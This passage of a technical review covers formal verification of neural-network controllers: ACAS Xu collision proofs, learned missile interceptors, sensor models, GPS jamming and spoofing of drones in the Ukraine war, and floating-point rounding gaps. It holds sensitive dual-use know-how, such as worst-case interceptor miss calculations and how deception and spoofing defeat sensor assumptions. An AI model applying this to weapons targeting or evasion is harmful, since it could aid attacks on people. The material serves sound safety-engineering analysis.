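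Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that backward analysis has had far less attention than forward analysis, partly because the known methods scaled badly. Bak and Tran got around this by rounding. Their modified system rounds positions to the nearest 500 ft, speeds to 100 ft/s and headings to 1.5 degrees before it runs the networks, so the networks see only a finite number of different inputs. The method then has four steps:

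1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups. A "collision" here means passing within 500 ft at the same height, and there were 1,267,200 groups.
2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded version of those positions, and keep only the positions where they would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat until no positions remain, which proves that group impossible, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart (about 18.5 km), which is where an encounter starts.

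Finding a collision usually took less than a minute. The original networks also produced collisions from the same starting points, so the rounding did not cause them. The table shows four of the collisions.

| Own speed | Intruder's speed | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get away. |
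| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back. |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | The aircraft start at different heights, and a long right turn ends in a collision. |
| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | After more than two minutes, a sudden switch from a left turn to a right turn ends in a collision. |

The second case is perhaps the worst, since there would have been no collision without the system. The third is marginal, with the aircraft 498.5 ft apart, just under the 500 ft limit. In the fourth, the switch happens as the intruder passes directly behind and the measured angle to it jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran think the jump is a likely cause of the failure. These results all come from an early prototype, so they don't show that any current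 version of ACAS Xu is unsafe.

Many of the collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with the aircraft's own speed limited to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. With finer rounding of position and speed, they proved the system was safe. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. For speeds from 950 to 1,000 ft/s the proof failed, and they eventually found the collision at 964.1 ft/s in the original system.

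This proof has three important limits. First, it applies only to the version with rounded inputs. Designers could install the rounding step on the aircraft, and Bak and Tran suggest that this might make certification easier with a small loss of performance. Second, the analysis checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 1,200 ft/s each would cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could collide between checks without the analysis detecting it. Bak and Tran say that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time. Third, few unmanned aircraft would meet the proof's speed assumption, because 1,000 ft/s (about 305 m/s) is close to the speed of sound.

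### Why simulation missed most of it

The networks' developers had already run 1.5 million simulated encounters, with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, and estimated the chance of a near collision at about one in 10,000. Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size under their own assumptions, drawing starting positions and speeds evenly from the whole operating range. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at the same height and 100 with them converging vertically.

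At the same height, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe runs on average, or about one in 88,000. With vertical convergence, the average was 0.07, or seven unsafe runs in 150 million, and at least 93 of the 100 batches contained none. An engineer who ran a single batch would probably have concluded that the system was safe in such encounters. The simulations also missed the more surprising failures, which occurred at high speed. With vertical convergence, the fastest own speed in any unsafe run was 343 ft/s, but the backward analysis found a failure at 964.1 ft/s.

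Simulation is still useful for estimating how often something goes wrong, which the proof doesn't show. In civil airspace, where other pilots are also trying to avoid a collision, a failure in one of 21 million random encounters may be tolerable, but it may not be if someone can deliberately bring about the encounter that causes it.

### Proofs without a time limit

Most closed-loop tools cover a fixed number of seconds. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) removes that limit for networks from a related system that advises aircraft to climb or descend. It starts from an existing proof that an aircraft stays safe indefinitely if it always chooses from a certain set of actions. The proof applies to the network if every output is in that set, so only single outputs remain to be checked.

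Each previous advisory has its own network. For an intruder in level flight, two of the eight networks were safe and six were unsafe. One of the unsafe networks issued a descend advisory to an aircraft that was already climbing, and a near collision followed six seconds later. The two safe results exclude "clear of conflict" advisories, and Teuber and colleagues found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder climbs or descends.

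*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) takes a simpler approach to networks of this kind. Engineers run the network on every point of a finite grid of inputs, compare each answer with the original table, and store the table's answer wherever the two differ. The combined system then provably agrees with the table at every grid point. But if the table leads to a collision, the corrected network will too.

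### Where the input bounds come from

Each of these results holds for a chosen range of speeds, distances and angles. Bak and Tran took theirs from the networks' training: 100 to 1,200 ft/s for the aircraft, 0 to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder, and distances up to 60,760 ft. This is sensible, because there is little reason to trust a network where it had no training examples. But the range the developers trained on may not match what the vehicle will meet. The drone in the earlier boundary example flies at 30 m/s (98 ft/s), slightly below the 100 ft/s minimum for the aircraft.

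*Nonlinear Optimal Guidance for Intercepting Moving Targets* (2025) describes a network that steers an interceptor and was trained on calculated trajectories within 30 km of the target. Its developers warn that the network cannot be used directly at longer ranges. They chose the 30 km limit when they generated the training data, so a proof for "all ranges up to 30 km" would take its limit from that choice.

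A network still produces an output when its input is outside the set the proof covers. The two-neuron network from the first worked example returns at least 1 for every input between 0 and 1, but it returns −3 for an input of 5, and nothing about that output indicates that the proof no longer applies. Engineers therefore need a separate rule for inputs outside the set. ACAS Xu, for example, always advises "clear of conflict" beyond 60,760 ft. Such a rule can contribute to a collision, as it did in the first one in the table, where it was too late to turn by the time the intruder came into range.

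### Learned interceptors

As with fielded weapons, there appears to be no published closed-loop proof from 2025 or 2026 for a learned missile guidance system, interceptor or combat aircraft. Developers of learned interceptors rely on simulations and flight tests, but their models show roughly what a proof would have to assume.

The most detailed model is in Gaudet (2026), *Reinforcement Learning Optimized Flight Control for Interception of High-Altitude Maneuvering Targets*. A network controls the fins of an interceptor that has to pass within 0.25 m of a target flying at 3,000 to 4,000 m/s. The simulated interceptor moves and rotates in three dimensions, and the model includes limits on the fins, sensor errors and uncertain aerodynamics. The interceptor starts at an altitude of 15 to 25 km and a speed of 2,300 to 2,600 m/s, no more than 5 degrees off a collision course. The simulation also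 gives it the target's exact relative velocity, which a real interceptor would have to estimate.

Gaudet points out that heating at these speeds can bend the airframe and fins in flight, so the aerodynamics may differ greatly from the design. A proof would need a plant model that covers every shape the interceptor might take. The network also stores information from earlier inputs, and a verifier would have to include that memory in the state, which makes the problem even larger.

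Simpler plant models are easier to analyse, but they can be too simple. *Learning Agile Intruder Interception using Differentiable Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) compares an interceptor trained on the full equations for a quadrotor with one trained on a point mass, which has a position and velocity but no orientation. Training on the full equations raised the interception rate by at least 30% on average. *Feedback Linearization-Based Guidance with Zero-Dynamics Correction for Guaranteed Interception* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee for a conventional guidance law without a neural network, but it models both the pursuer and the evader as point masses. The quadrotor result suggests some caution about applying that guarantee to a real missile, although the two vehicles are very different.

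Flight tests avoid this problem because they use the real vehicle. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning*, van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko (2026) trained a network to fly a small interceptor aircraft using a camera, as a cheap defence against Shahed-type attack drones. The interceptor successfully intercepted manoeuvring aircraft in flight tests. Such tests are good evidence, but only about the manoeuvres the targets flew.

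### Opponents are harder to bound than weather

Most of these models also include assumptions about how the target moves. In the quadrotor model, the intruder keeps a constant speed, which the developers admit isn't representative of an adversarial scenario. During training, Gaudet's target makes one of three kinds of manoeuvre, with a nominal limit of 4 g (four times the acceleration due to gravity). In tests, Gaudet found that the network also performed well against other manoeuvres.

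Weather needs a bound too, but engineers can measure gusts for years and pick a limit that real gusts will rarely exceed. An opponent's limits are usually secret and can change after the proof is finished, and the opponent chooses the timing. Teuber and colleagues studied a network that steers an airship in wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe over large parts of its input range, where failures required unlikely gusts. An opponent who knew about such a weakness would create the unlikely case on purpose.

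A worst-case, or game, formulation deals with timing by requiring the guarantee to hold for every move the opponent could make. Suppose an interceptor and a target fly straight at each other, and only sideways movement matters. The target can accelerate sideways at up to T and the interceptor at up to I, and the interceptor reacts after a delay d. If the target starts a full turn t seconds before impact, it moves ½Tt², and the interceptor can make up ½I(t − d)². The gap is largest when t = Id/(I − T), which gives a worst miss of

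½Td² × I/(I − T).

Gaudet's nominal limits are 4 g for the target and 20 g for the interceptor. With those figures and an invented delay of 0.1 s, the target can cause the largest miss by turning 0.125 s before impact. That miss is 0.245 m, just inside the 0.25 m that counts as a hit. Reversing direction doesn't help the target in this model, so the guarantee covers every manoeuvre up to 4 g.

If the target can pull 5 g, the worst miss is 0.33 m and the guarantee fails. If this target starts one full turn at a random moment in the last five seconds, it escapes only when the turn falls within a window of about 0.065 s. That happens about 1.3% of the time, so random tests might easily miss the problem. A target that could time its turn to within a few hundredths of a second would escape every time, which is difficult but might be possible if it can track the interceptor.

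A game formulation requires assumptions about what the opponent can do rather than what it will do. This is an improvement because physical limits are easier to estimate than intentions.

### What the game costs

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, the standard way to solve such games, computes for every combination of the players' states whether one side can force a win. Two aircraft moving in two dimensions can be described by three numbers giving their relative position and heading, so a grid with 101 points per number has about a million cells. Each further aircraft adds three numbers and multiplies the total by about a million. *HJ-Gauss* (2026) considers a game with 15 rockets and 45 numbers, for which a grid would need about 10⁹⁰ cells. Its method avoids the grid by random sampling, which makes the calculation feasible but produces estimates rather than the guaranteed bounds a proof would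 need.

Another option is to train a network to play the game. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a pursuing drone and an evading drone that learn by playing against each other. The pursuer outperformed conventional methods in simulations and real flights. But results against a trained opponent depend on how well it was trained. In a simulated game from *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026), two learned pursuers caught a standard evader in 88% of trials and a learned evader in only 42%. A better evader might lower the rate further, so neither percentage is a bound.

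Games can also be too pessimistic to be useful. Bak and Tran acknowledge that a collision-avoidance system can clearly fail if the intruder is faster and steers for a collision. If no controller could avoid such an intruder, the proof has to assume that none will appear, but a military drone may meet exactly that kind.

Properties that don't depend on the opponent's movement are therefore much easier to guarantee. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a safety filter on a modified F-16 to enforce limits on altitude, acceleration and position. The filter needs a model of the aircraft and a backup manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft safe, such as a return to level flight. It constantly predicts whether that manoeuvre would still work, and blends it into the pilot's commands as the aircraft nears a limit. In 14 scenarios over five flights, the aircraft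 stayed within every limit, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, the filter could override the pilot's commands, unlike those of a real opponent.

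## What do proofs assume about the sensors?

Many of the proofs described so far assume that the controller receives the vehicle's exact position and speed. A real controller has to estimate these from sensor readings, which can be wrong. A proof about a real vehicle therefore needs a sensor model, which describes what the sensors report in each situation.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) models the sensor as a function h(s, ξ), where s is the vehicle's true state and ξ is everything else that affects the reading, such as lighting and weather. The controller receives h(s, ξ) instead of s, and the proof has to hold for every ξ in a stated set. The proof's assumptions about the sensor can fail if h describes the sensor incorrectly or if the real ξ lies outside the set.

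Researchers use five main kinds of sensor model.

| Sensor model | What the proof takes as given | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state | The controller receives the true state | All sensor error |
| Bounded error | Every reading is within a fixed distance of the truth | Any larger error, however rare |
| Geometric model | Readings follow from the positions and shapes of nearby objects | Reflections, dirt, and objects missing from the map |
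| Learned image generator | The camera produces only images that a trained network can draw | Every other image |
| Estimated error probabilities | Errors occur as often as they did in a set of test data | Conditions unlike those in the data |

Exact state is the easiest sensor model to analyse, and Akinwande and colleagues note that most of the verification literature uses it. A proof can also combine sensor models. In one of their examples, a car's braking system estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images but receives the car's exact speed.

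The braking drone from the earlier example uses a bounded-error model, with a limit of 5 m on the position error. A limit that holds is hard to find. Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that a worst-case limit on a network's perception error may be impossible to get without strong and often unrealistic assumptions. A very loose limit is more likely to hold, but it may make it impossible to prove anything useful.

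Engineers can instead measure the errors and accept a guarantee that holds with a stated probability, usually by using conformal prediction. Suppose they record the largest position error on each of 99 test flights and sort the results from smallest to largest. If the next flight is like the others, its largest error is equally likely to fall in any of 100 places in the ranking, so there is at least a 95% chance that it is no larger than the 95th recorded error. This holds whatever distribution the errors follow. "Like the others" means that shuffling the order of all 100 flights would not change the probabilities, a condition statisticians call exchangeability.

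*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a simulated racing car that uses a laser sensor to steer round a corner. Most of the error occurred near the corner, so each part of the track was given its own error limit. The calculation, which took more than 200 hours, showed with 95% confidence that the car stays about 21 cm from the walls for five seconds.

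Researchers can also put the error rates into the model. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for TaxiNet, the taxiing system described earlier. An error rate averaged over bright and dark days may be wrong for both, and *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) describes building a separate set of error probabilities for each environment.

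### A car that steers by laser

The clearest test of a sensor model against reality comes from a 1/10-scale racing car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural networks to steer the car along a corridor and round a right-angled turn. Its only sensor was LiDAR, which sends out laser beams in many directions and measures the distance to whatever each one hits. Ten times a second, the network received these distances and chose a steering angle of up to 15 degrees either way. They set out to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm strip in the middle of the corridor would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds.

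The verification used a geometric sensor model. If the shortest line from the car to a wall is d metres long, a ray at an angle α to that line should read d/cos α. For a wall 1 m away and a ray at 75 degrees, that is 3.9 m. If the car's heading is uncertain by 2 degrees either way, the reading could be anything from 3.4 to 4.4 m. Near a corner, the same uncertainty can move a ray from one wall to another, and the verifier has to check both possibilities, so the work can grow exponentially with the number of rays. Analysing the network took only about 10% of the total time, and analysing the car and its sensor took the rest.

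A full scan from this LiDAR has 1,081 rays. The verifier handled 21 rays for seven of 12 controllers. For one controller with 41 rays, it finished within a day on all but two of the 100 slices into which the researchers had divided the starting strip. It did not finish for either of the two controllers with 61 rays.

Ivanov and colleagues then tested the twelve 21-ray controllers on the real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the modelled one. Each controller made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. A run counted as safe if the car didn't hit a wall. TD3 is a later variant of the DDPG training algorithm, meant to make training more stable.

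| Controllers | Verified? | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DDPG controller | Yes | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Second DDPG controller | Yes | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Five TD3 controllers | Yes | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 (9 of 10 each) |
| Four other DDPG controllers | No | 36 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| One other TD3 controller | No | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The extra crashes happened because shiny surfaces deflected some of the LiDAR's rays. When a deflected ray doesn't return to the sensor, the LiDAR records its maximum range of 5 m, as if the way were clear. In the geometric model, every ray that reaches a wall gives the distance to that wall, so the proof didn't cover scans with these false gaps.

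Ivanov and colleagues checked this explanation by deleting five random rays around the turn in simulation. The controller that had gone from 9 safe runs to 0 was safe in 24% of simulated runs, and two of the verified TD3 controllers were safe in 75% and 83%. The researchers tried to train a network that could tolerate such gaps but failed.

Having a proof made little difference to how safely the cars drove. With the surfaces covered, the verified controllers were safe in 64 of 70 runs (91%) and the unverified ones in 45 of 50 (90%). With the surfaces uncovered, the figures were 67% and 58%. The training algorithm mattered much more, since TD3 controllers were safe in 90% of uncovered runs and DDPG controllers in 37%. Ivanov and colleagues write that verification was strongly correlated with safe performance in the covered corridor. The counts better support their other conclusion, that the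 LiDAR model is fairly accurate when there are no reflections. An unverified controller may still drive well, because a verifier that runs out of time hasn't found a fault in it.

Verifying the two DDPG controllers required cutting the starting strip into slices of 0.2 cm, while 0.5 cm was enough for the five TD3 controllers. The researchers suggest that needing smaller slices is a sign of a network that is more sensitive to its inputs. A certificate that recorded only "verified" would have left out the slice size.

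With only ten runs per setting, nine safe runs are compatible with a true crash rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, so the experiment can't rank controllers that scored 8, 9 and 10. It can still show large effects. If uncovering the surfaces had made no difference, scores as far apart as 9 and 0 would occur about once in 8,000 tries, and scores as far apart as 9 and 2 about once in 180. The experiment also used one car and one corridor, so it is weak evidence of how often reflections would cause crashes elsewhere. Even with the surfaces covered, verified controllers crashed six times in 70 runs, although the proof allows no crashes. The researchers blame LiDAR faults that they could not completely eliminate.

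### Replacing the camera with an image generator

For a camera, the geometric approach mostly breaks down, because nobody can write a formula for every picture that looks like a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a second neural network to draw the pictures instead. Their example is an aircraft that has to steer along a runway using a camera on its wing. The method has four steps:

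1. Collect 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each with a known distance from the centre line and a known heading.
2. Train a generator that takes the distance, the heading and two extra numbers, and draws a matching image. The extra numbers account for differences between images from the same position, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.
3. Connect the generator's output to the input of the network that steers. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is few enough for ordinary verification tools.
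4. Divide the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculate every steering command the combined network could give in each cell, and follow where the aircraft could go.

Katz and colleagues proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a reasonably small heading error stays on the runway, gets close to the centre line within 16 seconds, and then stays close to it.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator's training images all came from a simulator and showed a single 200 m stretch of one runway. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) lists the simplifications that made the analysis possible. Katz and colleagues reduced colour images of 200 by 360 pixels to grey ones of 8 by 16, and they replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it. They left other weather and times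 of day to future work.

They also narrowed the proof after seeing their first results. The generator tended to produce flawed images when the two extra numbers were near the ends of their range, so the researchers restricted both numbers to between −0.8 and 0.8 instead of between −1 and 1. This is reasonable if the flawed images never occur in reality, and their measurements suggested the generator still matched the training images about as well. But the decision depended on their judgement of which images were realistic, and the proof assumes that judgement is correct.

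To find out how much the generator leaves out, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. They expected exact matches to be unlikely, so the proof, taken literally, probably doesn't cover even most of the training images. The steering network may well give similar outputs for nearly identical images, but showing this would require a separate proof of local robustness.

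Akinwande and colleagues have since improved on this approach with a generator that has settings for physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof can state the conditions it covers. The two extra numbers in the runway generator have no physical meaning, so nobody can say what lighting a range of −0.8 to 0.8 corresponds to. Their main test uses a simulated car that has to brake before it reaches an obstacle, and they divide the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. With an older generator that draws grey images, their method proved 6,536 cells safe and found failures in the other 3,464, while earlier work had left 3,868 undecided. With the new generator and colour images, it has settled just over 80% of the cells so far.

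The analysis took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, even though the grey images measured only 32 by 32 pixels. More accurate perception made the task harder. In about ten hours of computing, the method verified 120 cells with a simple distance-estimating network, but only 10 with a larger one whose errors were less than half as big. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to the camera it replaces.

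A proof about a missile seeker would need a generator that could produce images of burning vehicles, camouflage nets and decoys. Nobody seems to have published one for use in a proof, and an enemy would have good reason to present the seeker with something the generator had never produced.

### Jamming, spoofing and smoke

In many cases during recent fighting, sensors behaved in ways that no ordinary sensor model describes. None of these cases is known to have involved a neural network proof, but they show how often a proof's assumptions about sensors would be false.

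Satellite navigation is the best-documented example. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) describes two main forms of attack: jamming, which drowns the satellite signal in noise until the receiver can't fix its position, and spoofing, which sends a stronger, counterfeit signal that the receiver treats as genuine. According to Lithuania, Russia has used spoofing to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. One of the stray drones hit an oil depot in Latvia on 7 May 2026, and a Romanian F-16 shot down another over Estonia on 19 May. That month Lithuania counted 36 spoofing transmitters, up from three at the start of 2025. Their range was up to 450 km. In November, Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reported that jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad were still affecting the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones.

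Jamming is easier to account for in a proof than spoofing. A program can usually detect that it has no position, and its designers can prove something about what it does next. A spoofed position looks like any other position, just as the reflected laser ray reached the network as an ordinary reading. Nobody arranged the shiny surfaces in that corridor to deceive the car, but an opponent could create such reflections deliberately.

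Even jamming can make a proof inapplicable if the weapon has a fallback mode. NV's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December 2026 that electronic warfare over Kyiv was forcing Russian drones to select targets using their on-board systems. A proof about how a drone flies to given coordinates would not apply once the drone starts choosing its own targets.

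Smoke can defeat several kinds of sensor at once. *New Army smokescreen disables radar tracking, infrared and more* (Szondy, 2026) describes a US Army test that released 13.6 kg of coated fibres to disrupt radar. The Army wants a screen that hides soldiers from the naked eye, night vision, infrared sensors and radar. The test took place at a proving ground, so it shows that such screens are becoming possible, not that drones already face them.

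Armies also change the sensors on weapons already in service. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine finds Russia's Geran drones fitted with a compass*, reports that Russia has begun adding magnetometers to its Geran attack drones because magnetometers aren't affected by satellite jamming. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes another addition, a navigation system that compares the ground below with stored pictures. A sensor model written for the original drone would not describe either addition.

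Sensors also wear out and break. Even in a university corridor, Ivanov and colleagues had to ignore part of their LiDAR's field of view because of hardware problems, and they found its readings unreliable beyond 5 m. They knew about the fault, so they could restrict their model to the part of the view that worked, but a munition with a cracked lens may be unable to detect the damage.

### Why measured limits don't cover deception

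Engineers can estimate a limit on random sensor errors from past flights, as they can for gusts from years of measurements. But the limit holds only if the next flight is like the recorded ones. If an enemy switches on a spoofer before that flight, the chance of an error above the limit may be close to 100%.

Data from a million flights without spoofing would not help, because it contains no information about what the spoofer can do. Data from flights under last year's spoofing is more useful, but it can be used to set a limit only for last year's spoofers, and Lithuania's count rose twelvefold in under a year and a half.

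A deceiver can also adapt to what the sensor's user expects. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, recalls that a first mission in the Pokrovsk command post in January 2025 was to make a fake radio call, because the Ukrainians knew Russian forces were listening. Likewise, an enemy who knows that a drone rejects sudden jumps in position can shift the false signal slowly. Such tricks will probably become more common. Trevithick (2026), in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army*, reports that deception is becoming a primary task for uncrewed vehicles in the Army's new concept of operations.

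The distinction is less sharp in practice, because ordinary errors also change when a vehicle moves to a new place, as they did when the car met uncovered surfaces, though only an enemy looks for the worst case. Whether engineers can detect such a change in the errors is a separate problem.

### What wider limits and extra sensors can do

Designers can assume larger sensor errors, but this shrinks the area in which the braking drone can fly at full speed. Suppose its authorised area is a square 500 m across. With a 5 m limit on position error, it brakes 86 m from each edge, so it can fly at full speed in a central square 328 m across, or 43% of the area. If the designers raise the limit to 40 m to allow for some spoofing, the drone brakes 121 m from each edge and the central square shrinks to 27% of the area. With a limit of 169 m, it can't fly at full speed anywhere in the area. The drone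 could fly more slowly instead. At 15 m/s it needs only about 22 m to stop, so even with the 40 m limit it would brake 62 m from each edge. Neither a larger error limit nor a lower speed would have helped the drones that ended up in the wrong country.

Using several sensors can work better. Suppose the drone takes three separate measurements of its distance to the boundary and uses the middle value. If an enemy falsifies one of them by any amount, the other two are still within 5 m of the true distance. The middle value is either one of those two or lies between them, so it is also within 5 m, and the original proof works unchanged. The designers no longer have to assume a limit on the size of a false reading, but they do have to assume that no enemy can falsify two of the three measurements at once.

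That assumption depends on how independent the sensors are. Three satellite receivers that pick up the same counterfeit signal count as one. Most threats don't affect a camera, an infrared sensor and a radar all at once, but a smokescreen that blocked all three would. Inertial sensors, which track movement from inside the vehicle, are very hard to deceive from outside, but their errors build up. If an acceleration reading is off by a constant 0.01 m/s² (an invented figure), the calculated position is off by 4.5 m after 30 seconds and by 1,800 m after ten minutes. Such a sensor could replace a jammed receiver during a short final approach, but on a long flight it would need regular corrections from another source.

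Better antennas are a third option, and there is some evidence that they work in war. An antenna with several elements can combine their signals to cancel interference from particular directions. In theory, n elements can cancel up to n − 1 sources. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua, which used satellite images to count the craters left by Russian guided bombs. In an area near Selydove in June 2025, 285 of 704 craters lay outside open fields, about 1.3 times as many as chance would produce. In an area near Huliaipole between May and July 2026, the ratio was between nearly 2 and 3.5. The researchers credit the improvement mainly to antennas with more elements. They don't know what the bombs were aimed at, and the two areas may differ in other ways, so the ratio is a rough measure of accuracy. The ratio also fell slightly between May and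 July, which they think may mean Ukrainian jamming was adapting.

With an antenna of this kind, a proof would assume a limit on the number and placement of enemy transmitters instead of a limit on position error. Designers can at least estimate that limit from intelligence, as they can estimate how hard a target can turn. But both the estimate and the antenna can go out of date quickly. Russia had begun replacing four-element antennas on its guided bombs with eight-element ones by March 2024, and 12-element versions appeared in April 2025. *Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Ukrainian experts expected drones with 20-element antennas. A developer who had proved something about such a weapon would have had to recheck the sensor model after each change.

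## Does a proof in exact arithmetic hold for the rounded arithmetic of a real processor?

Most proofs about neural networks treat the network as a function on real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. A processor stores each number in a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or 64, and rounds the result of almost every operation. The program on a weapon therefore computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. Rounding is part of the implementation gap, the difference between the verified network and the deployed program.

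### One sum with two answers

Most networks run on floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation in base 2. A 64-bit number has one bit for the sign, 11 for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 52 for the digits. A 32-bit number has 8 for the exponent and 23 for the digits. Since the number of digits is fixed, the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers get larger. Just above 2^53 (about 9 quadrillion), 64-bit numbers are 2 apart. The number 2^53 + 1 falls in a gap, so the processor rounds it to 2^53.

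Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on its order, as Szász and colleagues illustrate. Working from left to right, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, because the 1 disappears in the first step. Rearranged as 2^53 − 2^53 + 1, it gives 1. Precision also matters, since 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

An error of 1 is tiny compared with 2^53, but here it is as large as the correct answer. Rounding becomes dangerous when large numbers cancel and leave a small result, which engineers can cause by accident. For example, a drone might store its own position and that of a boundary as distances from the centre of the Earth, about 6.4 million metres, in 32-bit numbers. Numbers of that size are 0.5 m apart, so rounding both positions could make the calculated distance between them wrong by up to 0.5 m. If the drone stored the distance itself, say 86 m, the rounding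 error would be less than a hundredth of a millimetre.

Every neuron adds up a list of products, often hundreds or thousands, and a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum into pieces that it adds in parallel. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the hardware fixes the order within the smallest pieces and the software fixes it above that level. The order then depends only on the software and the shape of the input. But some GPU programs add partial results in whatever order they finish, and that order can change from one run to the next.

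*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) points out that ONNX, the standard format for exchanging networks, doesn't necessarily prescribe the order of operations. This has caused trouble in the annual competition between verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could produce different outputs on different hardware, so an input that broke a property on one machine might not break it on another.

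Earlier competitions dealt with this by accepting counterexamples that broke the property only if a small tolerance was allowed. The judges could therefore, in principle, accept both one tool's proof of a property and another tool's counterexample to it. For 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample through one fixed version of one program and stopped allowing any tolerance on the inputs. A tool still got points if its counterexample's output missed a violation by no more than 0.0001, but the judges didn't use that result against a tool that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no such rule can settle borderline cases for every implementation at once.

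### What a verifier actually bounds

A theorem that is true of a function can be false of the program that computes it, because the program rounds. SoftSign, which some networks use in place of ReLU, is the function x/(1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, it never falls as x rises. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic, raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994.

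A verifier is also a program, so its own arithmetic is rounded too. Carefully written verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the exact value lies between them. Szász and colleagues call this guarantee theoretical soundness. They contrast it with practical soundness, which requires the bounds to contain every output that the deployed program could produce. More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't provide practical soundness, because it only tightens the bounds on what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

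A proof in exact arithmetic may not hold for a processor that rounds, even for a sum of three numbers. Suppose the verifier calculates (1 + 1) + 2^53. Neither step needs rounding, so its lower and upper bounds are both 2^53 + 2, the exact sum. A processor that adds the same numbers in the opposite order calculates 2^53 + 1, rounds it to 2^53, adds the second 1 and rounds to 2^53 again. Its answer is outside the verifier's bounds, even though they are correct for the exact sum.

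Szász and colleagues prove that if a computing environment allows every order of addition, then for any of the standard rounding rules there are inputs and an order for which the verifier's interval misses an output that another order produces. The theorem concerns plain sums, but every neuron contains one, so the problem also affects networks. It affects more elaborate methods too, including the sloping-line bounds that the best tools use, because on a plain sum they reduce to intervals or something very close to them.

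If the verifier adds in the same order as the deployed program, however, with the same precision and rounding rule, its interval always contains the program's output. When the order is unknown, the verifier would have to find the order that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues show by example that adding the largest numbers first does not always give that result. They suspect that the search is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast in every case.

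A weapon may have an advantage over a data centre because its order of addition could well be fixed. It has one type of processor and one version of the software, and it probably handles one image at a time. Engineers can also work out the order from the behaviour of the hardware and software, using measurement tools such as FPRev, which *TAO* (2025) mentions. They would have to repeat the measurement, and perhaps the proof, after any software update that changed the order.

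### Networks built to exploit rounding

Researchers had exploited rounding errors in neural network verification before. In 2020, Jia and Rinard found inputs that a network misclassified in floating-point arithmetic, although a verifier had passed the network as robust. In 2021, Zombori and colleagues built networks that exploited numerical errors in the verifier itself.

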